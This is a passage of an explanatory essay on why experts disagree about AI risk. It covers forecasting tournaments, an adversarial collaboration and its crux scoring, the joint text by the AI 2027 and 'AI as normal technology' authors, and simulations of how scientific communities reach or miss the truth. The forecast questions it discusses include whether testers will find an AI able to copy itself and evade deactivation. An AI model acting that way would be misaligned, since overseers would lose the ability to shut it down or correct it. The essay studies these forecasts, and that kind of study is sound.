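The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, but the experts were further off on green technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. People who generally expect technology to advance quickly would do well on AI and badly on carbon capture, as the experts did.

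The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. The experts' advantage on the AI questions is some evidence that the concerned side judges the speed of progress better, but it is little evidence about whether people will lose control of AI or whether an AI could kill everyone. Those steps account for much of the gap between 3% and 0.38%. Four questions are also a small sample, especially since all of them depended on progress in the same kind of model.

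### Eight weeks with the other side

Critics of the tournament suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find questions and tests that could settle their dispute. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

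The organisers recruited 11 "sceptics" who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament, nine of them superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well, whom the organisers expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. Both groups expected AI to become highly capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

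The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each spoke by video with someone from the other group. Each pair had to summarise each other's views and then look for a crux, a question whose answer would change their forecasts. Moderators attended most of the calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned experts from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

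The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned group's forecast fell. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public responded to AI risk after GPT-4's release. A comparison group that followed the news without joining the discussion would have shown how much the discussion contributed.

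Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the organisers judged that the two groups' lists largely matched. Both groups, for example, said the sceptics' case rested on how many things would have to go wrong and how hard it is to kill everyone. However, some participants still thought the other group misunderstood them.

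The groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. For the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a collapse in human well-being, the sceptics gave a median probability of 30% and the concerned group 40%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

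Rosenberg and colleagues trace this to assumptions that go beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had wiped out many others. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that humanity would die out, while the concerned group thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

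### How a crux is scored

Learning the answer to a good crux should bring two people closer to agreement, so the institute scored each question by how much it should narrow their disagreement on average. Suppose Ana, who is worried about AI, thinks there is a 50% chance that by 2030 testers will find an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Ben, who is not worried, thinks there is a 10% chance.

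| | Ana's forecast of catastrophe | Ben's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30% | 2% | 28 points |
| If testers find such a system | 40% | 11% | 29 points |
| If they do not | 20% | 1% | 19 points |

The method needs a single probability for the crux, so it takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds. Ana's odds are 1 to 1 and Ben's are 1 to 9, which gives 1 to 3, or 25%.

expected gap = 0.25 × 29 + 0.75 × 19 = 21.5 points

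Resolving the crux should therefore narrow the 28-point gap by 6.5 points, or 23%. All of this narrowing comes from Ana and Ben giving the crux different probabilities. A person's present forecast is already an average of what she would believe after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, so if Ana and Ben had given the crux the same probability, the expected gap would equal today's. A high score means two people disagree about the distant future partly because they expect different things in the next few years.

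Participants and organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, and participants made forecasts on the most promising. The best at narrowing disagreement was similar to the example: whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In the pair Rosenberg and colleagues use as typical, the forecasts were 0.2% and 22.9%, and they report that the answer should remove 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 points. The simpler arithmetic above gives about one point because it doesn't use their logarithmic score, which gives more weight to changes in small probabilities.

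Most of that narrowing would come from the testers finding nothing, which would lower the median concerned participant's forecast from 25% to about 23%. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

So the best single question explained about a twentieth of the gap. Several questions together might explain more, but participants never said how they would react to a combination of events. Their answers were also unstable. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said two AI incidents with rising death tolls would raise the forecast of catastrophe to 37%. When concerned participants spent about an hour on a similar question, their median answer was 17%, lower than the group's original forecast.

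For each group, the most informative question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters becoming more worried, and the concerned group from well-known alignment researchers becoming less worried. That change among alignment researchers would not alter the median sceptic's view at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated a trusted person's change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared. This falls well short of Nguyen's echo chamber, because neither group had to think the other dishonest, but each gave the other's judgement little weight even after weeks of conversation.

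### Values, facts or forecasts

Arguments recorded outside structured settings can help to distinguish disagreements that more evidence could settle from disagreements about values. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to break down what guests had said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series that features many scientists and technologists. The models divided each argument into premises of five kinds. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, whether or not the speakers had met, and looked for root disagreements, which would remain if the speakers settled all the others.

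The examples below come from the arguments of Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist.

| Kind of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant will block manipulation by other AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
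| Factual | Nobody has kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Permanent control of AI is like a perpetual motion machine | about 5% | about 4% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of the root disagreements but less than half of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Arguments about jobs follow a similar pattern. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, because speakers disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, but there were too few of these arguments to be sure.

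The result depends on unstated premises. The models filled in at least one missing step for 76% of the conclusions, and speakers left out evaluative premises more often than any other kind. Two reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them. This supports the quality of the extraction, but not the models' classification of the disagreements.

A more serious limit is that Koçak and colleagues compared optimists with pessimists about the same risk, while the AI safety and AI ethics camps argue largely about which risks deserve attention first. The comparison would barely capture the view of a guest who thought extinction possible but exploitation more urgent, so it cannot show that the dispute over the pause letter was about forecasts rather than values.

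The adversarial collaboration supports Koçak and colleagues' conclusion less than they suggest when they cite it as independent evidence. Its participants spent their time estimating probabilities, and people with opposite values can give the same estimate, so the format left little room for moral disagreement to appear. The institute's sceptics and concerned participants also disagreed about what kind of evidence to trust, and that disagreement does not fit easily into any of the five kinds of premise.

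### Rival forecasters write together

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. The same month, Narayanan and Kapoor published their case that AI will spread gradually, like electricity. The two teams debated in public. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

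The text grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The published version lists 11 points of agreement. Several depend on the concept of "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. They agree that nobody has solved alignment and that AI should not control critical systems. They also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and they think it would be dangerous for a company to improve its AI rapidly in secret.

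The remaining disagreement is mostly about what would slow AI down. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would still have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time, and they expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. On safety, Kokotajlo's team consider alignment essential because they expect other controls to fail against a superhuman system, while Narayanan and Kapoor trust those controls more. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Lifland's 2035 and Larsen's 2033, all later than their estimates when they published *AI 2027*, partly because they had revised a timeline model that outsiders had criticised.

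Both teams acknowledge that the remaining gap is substantial. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's team calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, has a section on why a "middle ground" is hard to find.

People in the institute's projects also agreed more about the next few years than about the rest of the century. Ordinary news may therefore do little to settle the argument soon, because both teams expect much of the same news. Their shared expectations can also be wrong. For example, both teams expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That now looks too cautious, at least in mathematics, because AI systems had proved long-open conjectures by November 2026.

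### A shared demand without shared reasons

On 22 October 2025, three weeks before the joint text appeared, the Future of Life Institute released a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The first people to sign included Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Almost 65,000 people had signed by the time of a later newsletter from the institute, far more than had agreed to the joint text.

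The signatories gave very different reasons. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the risk of extinction and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt on companies that "groom our kids" and make money from advertising. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, feared for "our common humanity". The evangelical leader Walter Kim wanted clear moral limits.

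In the joint text, five people who disagreed about the future wrote down exactly where they agreed and where they did not, and readers can check their forecasts. The statement attracted far more signatories by leaving out their reasons. A legislator might learn from it that a ban has support on the left and right, but the signatures are not evidence that the signatories had exchanged ideas or would agree on what to do next.

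The statement also postpones the dispute about whether superintelligence can be safe. Its first condition for lifting the prohibition is a scientific consensus, but after eight weeks of paid discussion, the institute's two groups still estimated the risk at 0.12% and 20%. If scientists remain that far apart, the prohibition would continue indefinitely, which some signatories may want and others may not have considered.

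### Whether lack of contact explains the disagreement

Isolation is not the main reason the people in these exchanges disagree about AI risk. If it were, weeks of contact should have brought participants in the adversarial collaboration much closer, but they learned each other's arguments and mostly kept their own forecasts. Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their colleagues knew each other's work well enough to write together and still disagreed about the long run.

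Isolation may still have helped to create the disagreement. Someone who has spent ten years among people who reason from theory, or from historical frequencies, may have learned from them which kind of evidence to trust, and eight weeks might be too short to undo that. The projects tested whether contact removes the disagreement, not how it began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much of a person's belief comes from explicit argument and how much from a worldview that is hard to put into words.

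Results from 22 selected and paid people may be weak evidence about X or Reddit. The organisers chose participants who already disagreed strongly, which left out the undecided people whom an argument is most likely to move. They also chose people who would cooperate, and gave them moderators and time. Many people on open platforms have never heard the other side's case, so lack of contact could matter a great deal for them. Even most AI experts in Severin Field's survey did not know the term "instrumental convergence".

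The reply is a good reason not to apply the result to everyone who posts about AI, but a weaker defence of the idea that the camps' leading members would agree if they talked more. The institute gave participants better conditions for changing their minds than any platform does, and people with equally firm views are unlikely to be more open to persuasion in a hostile thread on X. Whether discussion would persuade newcomers and the undecided remains untested.

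Contact can also be useful without producing agreement. The sceptics and the concerned group did not settle who was right, but they wrote down what each side expects by 2030 and how the outcomes should change their forecasts. This would have been hard without talking, because neither side would have known which questions mattered to the other. If METR or a similar group finds by the end of 2030 that an AI can replicate itself and evade deactivation, anyone can check whether the sceptics become as worried as they said they would.

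## When separate groups reason better and when they reason worse

The forecasters still disagreed after contact with each other, but people can agree and still be wrong. If everyone in a community makes the same mistake, nobody will notice it. Philosophers and social scientists have therefore asked whether keeping groups partly apart can help a community find the truth. Their evidence comes from simulations, laboratory experiments and Wikipedia. None of it concerns AI risk, so applying it to the camps requires inference.

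### How bad luck spreads

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman imagines four medical researchers choosing between a well-understood old treatment and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is in fact better, but both researchers get slightly discouraging results. Each result was 40% likely if the new treatment is better and 60% likely if it is worse.

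Once all four hear both results, their estimates fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%, and they all choose the old treatment. They then learn nothing more about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's bad result, her estimate would have been 56%, and she would have kept testing.

Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers. Each researcher started with a random estimate, used the treatment that seemed better, and revised her estimate using her own results and those of the colleagues she was connected to. Groups arranged in a ring, where each person heard from two neighbours, found the truth more often but more slowly than groups in which everyone heard from everyone else.

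He tested every possible network for groups of up to six people. Groups with more of the possible ties found the truth less often. Yet in four of the five most reliable six-person networks, removing any one tie would have split the group in two. His result therefore favours sparse contact over dense contact, but it doesn't support complete isolation.

### Two groups and twenty trials

A smaller example shows both the benefit and the drawback. Suppose a new method succeeds 55% of the time and the old one 50%, and a group drops the new method if fewer than half of its trials succeed.

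If two groups pool 20 trials, the chance of nine or fewer successes is about 25%, and then both drop the method. If each group runs ten trials alone, each has a 26% chance of four or fewer successes:

both drop it = 0.26 × 0.26 ≈ 0.07

exactly one drops it = 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 ≈ 0.39

Separation cuts the chance that everyone abandons a good method from 25% to 7%, because the two groups seldom make the mistake together. Each group is still wrong 26% of the time, slightly more often than the pooled groups. In 39% of cases, one group drops the method while the other keeps it, and the group that drops it stays wrong unless it later sees the other's results.

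The timing of the exchange also matters. If the groups share results immediately after their ten trials, they have the same 20 results as the pooled groups and the same 25% chance of dropping the method. In nearly half of the cases where only one group had dropped it, the combined results would lead the successful group to drop it too. If the successful group runs another 100 trials before sharing, the combined results will favour the method about 84% of the time.

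### How often the benefit appears

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks often disappears. In Zollman's version, the new treatment succeeded 50.1% of the time and the old one 50%, a difference that is very hard to detect. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of the ring, a sparse network, shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment succeeded 51% of the time and disappeared at 52.5%.

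The advantage of less contact also shrinks as groups grow. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, fully connected groups reached the truth in 99.12% of runs and rings in 100%, but the rings took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected groups. Less contact helps only when there are few researchers, little data per round and a small difference between the options. The two-group example meets these conditions because ten trials provide so little data. If each group ran 1,000 trials, each would wrongly drop the method less than once in a thousand times, so separation would prevent almost no errors.

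Rosenstock and colleagues also find it strange to respond to a shortage of data by sharing less of it. They would rather have some researchers keep testing unpopular options, or require more evidence before anyone decides. The example supports them. Pooled groups that waited for 200 trials would drop the method about 7% of the time, as rarely as two separate groups both drop it after ten trials each. Neither pooled group would drop it alone, but they would need ten times as many trials, which may be impossible when data are scarce.

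Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called reducing contact "a robustly poor recommendation" in the abstract of their 2016 preprint. They were more cautious in the published paper, concluding that the simulations should make people less confident that the effect is common in real communities, since nobody knows which simulation settings match those communities.

### Experiments on copying

Many problems have hundreds of possible solutions instead of two. Researchers picture the solutions as points on a landscape, where height stands for quality. Anyone who keeps climbing will reach the top if there is only one hill, but may stop on a low one if there are many. People who copy the highest climber they can see may then all end up on the same low hill.

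*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) says that many models of group problem-solving assume people use their contacts only to copy whoever is doing better. Lazer and Friedman concluded from a simulation that the faster a network spreads information, the worse the group does in the long run. Mason and Watts reached the opposite conclusion in *Collaborative learning in networks*, an experiment with 256 online sessions and groups of 16 people. *Copy or collaborate?* quotes their finding that efficient networks, which spread information faster, "perform unambiguously better".

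Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, found an advantage in partial separation. They asked people in groups of six to invent a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients over 72 trials. Good combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths, and the best remedies required the third discovery on both. In fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone's remedies. Partly connected groups were split into three pairs, and from the 36th trial a member occasionally visited another pair.

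According to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*, 144 students took part, which makes 24 groups. The percentages Derex and Boyd report imply 12 groups of each kind.

| Third discovery reached | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| On path A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| On path B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| On both paths | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups led at first because members quickly copied each other's improvements. But everyone then followed the same path, and these groups found their best remedy after only 35 trials on average. The partly connected groups overtook them once visitors began carrying discoveries between pairs.

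Separation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs began on different paths, but after a visit they all adopted the path that was further ahead, before anyone had finished the other one. The task also favoured separation by design, since the best remedies required both paths. Derex and Boyd point out that small isolated groups outside the laboratory lose skills and invent more slowly, so the best level of contact is probably somewhere between isolation and full connection. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018) also favour intermediate fragmentation in *Divide and conquer*.

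Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict with Mason and Watts. As Derex and Boyd describe it, Mason and Watts's participants searched a map on which they could jump to any point, so a group that had settled on a poor solution could find a better one with a single lucky guess. A lucky guess is not enough when an invention depends on several earlier ones.

Group performance also depends on how people use what they see others do. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic found in simulations that networks that spread information slowly do better when people copy the best performer, while fast networks do better when people follow the majority. *Copy or collaborate?* reports that dense networks do better when people mainly combine what each knows, and sparse ones do better when people mainly copy. Consistent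 with these findings, Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, ran 16 data science competitions in which participants adopted a solution only if it beat their own, and the slower networks consistently found better solutions.

A later review, Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025), concludes that variety helps with hard problems but matters little for easy ones, and that preserving it usually slows agreement. The review counts Mason and Watts among the experiments in which limited information helped, which is hard to reconcile with Mason and Watts's own conclusion.

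These results suggest that the kind of contact between the AI camps may matter more than the amount. If safety and ethics researchers met mainly to adopt whichever method was most fashionable, more contact could leave them with fewer ideas overall. Writing papers together is closer to the kind of collaboration that benefits from dense ties.

### When people discount the other side's evidence

In Zollman's model, people believe every result they receive. In *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017), every simulated scientist is connected to every other, but each trusts a colleague's results less the further the colleague's beliefs are from her own. She reasons that someone who has reached the wrong conclusion is probably a poor researcher. All the scientists are honest, run equally good experiments and want the truth.

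The model has a setting, m, for how quickly trust falls as beliefs diverge. Rearranged, the rule is:

distrust = m × gap between the two beliefs, up to a maximum of 1

new belief = old belief + (1 − distrust) × (belief with full trust − old belief)

Suppose Ian thinks there is a 60% chance that a new method is better than the old one, Jill thinks there is a 20% chance, and m is 2. Both know that the new method succeeds either 60% or 40% of the time, and that the old one succeeds 50% of the time. Ian tries the new method ten times and it works seven times, which raises his belief to 88%. With full trust in Ian, Jill would rise to 56% and start testing the method herself. But her distrust is m times the gap between their starting beliefs, or 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so she moves only a fifth of the way, to 27%.

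The exchange has widened the gap between them from 40 points to 61, even though Ian's evidence was good and he shared all of it. With m at 2, distrust reaches its maximum at a gap of 50 points, so Jill now ignores Ian's results altogether. She goes back to the old method, which gives her no evidence about the new one, and will not change her mind while Ian remains confident.

Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, with between 2 and 20 scientists, half of the runs ended in stable disagreement, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the false belief. These shares depend on the settings, and a single holdout was enough for a run to count as disagreement. Without distrust, every run ended in agreement, usually on the truth. More distrust left more scientists with the false belief, and even distrust too weak to divide them permanently made agreement take two to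 three times as long. *Ignorance in Social Networks*, a 2023 study of variations on this model, also found that scientists take longer to reach the truth when they discount others' evidence.

The scientists in the model hear everything but believe only some of it, which is close to an echo chamber. O'Connor and Weatherall see a parallel in the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Doctors disagree about whether the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics, though both sides can read the same studies. Many on one side consider their opponents quacks, and many on the other suspect theirs of serving industry. The parallel makes the model plausible, but it does not show that distrust caused the dispute.

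There is some evidence that people judge sources this way. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) found that people sought help on non-political tasks from those who shared their politics, even when others were more accurate. In *Knowledge through social networks*, Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024) simulated people who cared only about accuracy but had little information about how reliable their sources were. A common way of estimating that reliability was enough to divide them, and the problem was worse in larger networks.

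Trusting everyone equally would also be unsafe. The tobacco industry paid for research that was meant to mislead, and O'Connor and Weatherall cite simulations in which scientists did better if they could learn to ignore a biased source. They suggest distrusting sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's, whatever those sources believe. This is fairer than judging people by their conclusions, though it could also count against a small camp that is right. They also suggest having neutral researchers review the evidence, since each side may trust them more than it trusts its opponents.

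### Partisan crowds and Wikipedia editors

Closed groups do not always become less accurate. In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola had people exchange beliefs about facts only with members of their own political party. Their beliefs became more accurate, and the two parties' beliefs moved closer together.

Two groups can become more accurate without talking to each other if the members who are furthest off change their minds the most. Suppose the true figure is 50 and three members of one party guess 50, 60 and 100, an average of 70. If the first two keep their guesses and the third switches to 70, the average falls to 60. If the other party starts too low and its least accurate members raise their guesses, the two parties' averages move closer together.

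Becker cautions in *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* (GW School of Media and Public Affairs) that the participants were motivated to be accurate. People who want to stir up controversy may behave differently, so the result is a poor guide to X. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed data from 2,885 participants in four experiments. It found that whether social influence helped depended on how much a few central people dominated the network and how the first guesses were distributed.

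*The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) found that Wikipedia teams with a wider political mix produced better articles on politics, on social issues and on science. The researchers studied about 230,000 articles. They scored each editor from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how much text the editor had added to liberal and conservative articles, and measured a team's political mix by the variance of these scores. A program graded the quality of the articles.

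The headline figure needs care. For political articles, a one-unit increase in variance multiplied the odds of a higher quality grade by 18.57. On this scale, however, one unit is the difference between a team of identical editors and a team split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. An increase of that size would multiply the odds by:

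18.57^0.04 ≈ 1.12

This is an improvement of about 12%. For social issues and science, where the reported multipliers were 2.06 and 1.90, it is about 3%. The political scores are also rough. Their correlation with the party that editors named in a survey was only 0.35, based on 28 people.

The discussion pages suggest how mixed teams improved the articles. The most mixed third of teams covered a 5.6% narrower range of topics than the least mixed third but used a 23.4% wider range of words. Mixed teams also argued more but made fewer toxic comments, and they appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources. Editors reported that the most bitter conflicts arose when one person faced a group of like-minded opponents.

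Shi and colleagues cannot rule out that people who choose to work with opponents are unusually cooperative. Wikipedia also has only one article per subject, so opponents who want to influence it have to agree on a text, and moderators can step in when they fail. The AI camps have no shared page like this. The nearest equivalent is the joint text that the *AI 2027* team and proponents of "AI as normal technology" wrote voluntarily.

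### Three conditions

Extending the two-group example shows when the benefits of separation outweigh its drawbacks. The table's assumptions are that a group that was right stays right and that the other group may later correct its mistake.

| Arrangement | Both groups wrong | Only one wrong | Average share of groups wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool results from the start | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Separate, with no later correction | 7% | 39% | 26% |
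| Separate, with half of the splits corrected | 7% | 19% | 16% |
| Separate, with every split corrected | 7% | 0% | 7% |

The first condition is that the groups have independent evidence. The chance that both drop the method is 7% only if their errors are uncorrelated. It rises to about 16% if the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and to 26% if both groups judge the same ten trials, in which case separation offers no protection.

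People can also lose their independence by hearing each other's conclusions without the evidence. Zollman's review gives the example of a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. Each person privately draws three marbles and then announces a guess. Suppose you go fourth and draw two blue and one red, and the three people before you all said "red". You should say "red" too, because the first person must have drawn at least two red. But the second and third may have drawn the same as you and reasoned the same way, so the three announcements may provide little more evidence than the first one alone.

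The second condition is that results still cross between the groups, preferably after each has had time to test its own idea. The third is trust in the other side's data, because a result that arrives and meets disbelief changes nothing. A mistaken group has to see the other's results, believe them, and find that they favour the method:

chance of correction = chance of seeing × chance of believing × chance that the results are convincing

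If each of the three steps has an 80% chance of happening, the chance of all three is 51%, which is roughly the third row of the table. About half of the mistakes would therefore remain.

### How far AI risk research meets them

AI risk research partly meets the first condition. The two camps mostly test systems in different ways, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to mislead both. But both depend on what a few companies disclose about their systems. They also often ask different questions, so one camp's work may not help correct the other's errors. For example, an audit that finds a hiring system unfair cannot correct a mistaken test for deception. The model fits best where the camps share a problem, such as badly designed benchmarks or explaining how a system reached a decision.

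It fits catastrophe worst, because nobody can run ten trials of losing control of a superintelligent system. People have to rely on arguments and indirect evidence, and many in one camp have learned the same arguments from the same few writers. Agreement among a thousand of them may be little more informative than the row of people saying "red".

A sizeable minority of papers in each field refer to the other, so some results do pass between the camps, though not many. This looks more like Zollman's sparse networks than complete separation. Warnings spread between the camps much faster on social media, but a post usually gives a conclusion without the data.

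Trust is probably the weakest of the three. After both the pause letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation, some critics immediately questioned the motives of the people giving the warning. But those were public quarrels, and researchers may be fairer when they read a paper. Nobody appears to have tested this. An experimenter could show safety and ethics researchers the same finding, attribute it at random to an author from one camp or the other, and ask how much it changed their minds.

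Even if all three conditions held, the benefit of separation might be small. In the simulations, separation helps most when questions are hard and data are scarce, as they are for AI risk. But it matters less when many people are working on the questions, and thousands work on AI risk. Separation also works slowly, which is a serious drawback if AI advances as fast as some of the forecasters expect.

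Whether separation helps also depends on which mistake does more harm. Suppose the new method is a safeguard for AI systems. If the main danger is that the whole field overlooks a safeguard that works, separate groups are better, because both drop it 7% of the time, compared with 25% for pooled groups. If a single developer without the safeguard could harm everyone, the chance that at least one group drops it matters most, and that chance is 25% for pooled groups and 45% for separate ones. Separation is then safer only if later exchange between the groups corrects more than about half of the cases in which just one group drops the safeguard.

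## How errors are corrected within and between camps

In the simulations, a mistaken group recovers if it sees the other side's results, believes them and finds them convincing. Two errors about AI that came to light in 2025 show how this can happen in practice. The head of an effective altruism group found one in a book by a critic of the AI industry, and a contributor to AI safety forums found the other in that camp's best-known forecast. Other claims have stayed in circulation long after people challenged them. These cases are direct evidence about AI discourse, but they are few. The research on Community Notes, X's system for correcting posts, mostly concerns politics and other subjects.

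### The water figure in *Empire of AI*

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI, came out in May 2025. One chapter describes a campaign against a Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district near Santiago, Chile. Hao wrote that the data centre could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's roughly 88,000 residents.

Andy Masley challenged the figure in November. Undark (2025) identifies him as the head of an effective altruism organisation in Washington, so he came from a movement close to AI safety and was an outsider to Hao's camp. Masley (2025) calculated that the district's 2019 water use given in the book's notes, 5,097,946 litres, came to about 0.16 litres per resident per day. People need to drink at least ten times that much to survive. He guessed that someone had recorded cubic metres as litres.

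Hao replied to him and went back to the source with a Chilean collaborator. In her correction, Hao (2025) explains that a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. A cubic metre is 1,000 litres, so the ratio changes by a factor of 1,000:

as printed: 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946 ≈ 1,045

corrected: 5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 ≈ 1.045

She acknowledged the error on X in November and published new wording on 17 December, about a month after the challenge and seven months after the book came out. She thanked Masley and accepted that a sense check would have caught the mistake.

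Hao also corrected the book's claim that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Her source, a study from the University of California, Riverside, gave that figure for withdrawal, which includes water that power stations take from a river and put back. Its estimate for consumption, meaning water that evaporates, was about a tenth as large. She replaced "consume" with "use."

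Hao and Masley still disagree about how much water the data centre would have used. Hao's corrected book says that it "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos", based on the most that Google could have drawn. Masley expects it would have used about a fifth of that maximum, because a Google site in Oregon with a similar limit did. Hao answers that researchers have not agreed on what discount to apply, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later, as Amazon did in Spain. Her sentence is accurate about the maximum, but many readers will take it as a forecast, so giving both numbers would have been better. Masley's working also needs correcting, because he converts a million gallons a day to 1.77 billion litres a year instead of 1.38 billion, though this hardly affects his conclusion.

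It is unclear how many of the book's readers learned of the correction, and nobody has asked its buyers what they believe. Hao announced the correction on X and on her website, and WIRED covered her admission in a story that Undark republished. Later printings should carry the new text, but copies already sold still have the error. She had also repeated the thousandfold claim in an interview with Tech Policy Press. Bateman and Masley (2026) were still discussing the error on a Carnegie Endowment podcast in July, so the correction has reached people interested in disputes about AI and water.

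Masley persuaded Hao even though he had called the chapter "wildly misleading" and the number "ridiculous", probably because she could check his claim without trusting him. She only had to look at a document and divide two numbers. He later praised her for being direct and for fixing both of the major errors he had found.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with an appendix that forecast when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do everything their best programmers can, but much faster and more cheaply. One of the appendix's models extrapolated the trend in AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that an AI completes 80% of the time.

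Eleven weeks later, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) argued that the model was badly built. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, says he is "not a Rationalist", but he published the critique as a member of the EA Forum and LessWrong, where Kokotajlo's team also posts.

His main objection concerned a curve to which the model gave a probability of about 40%. Each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all later doublings fit into a limited period:

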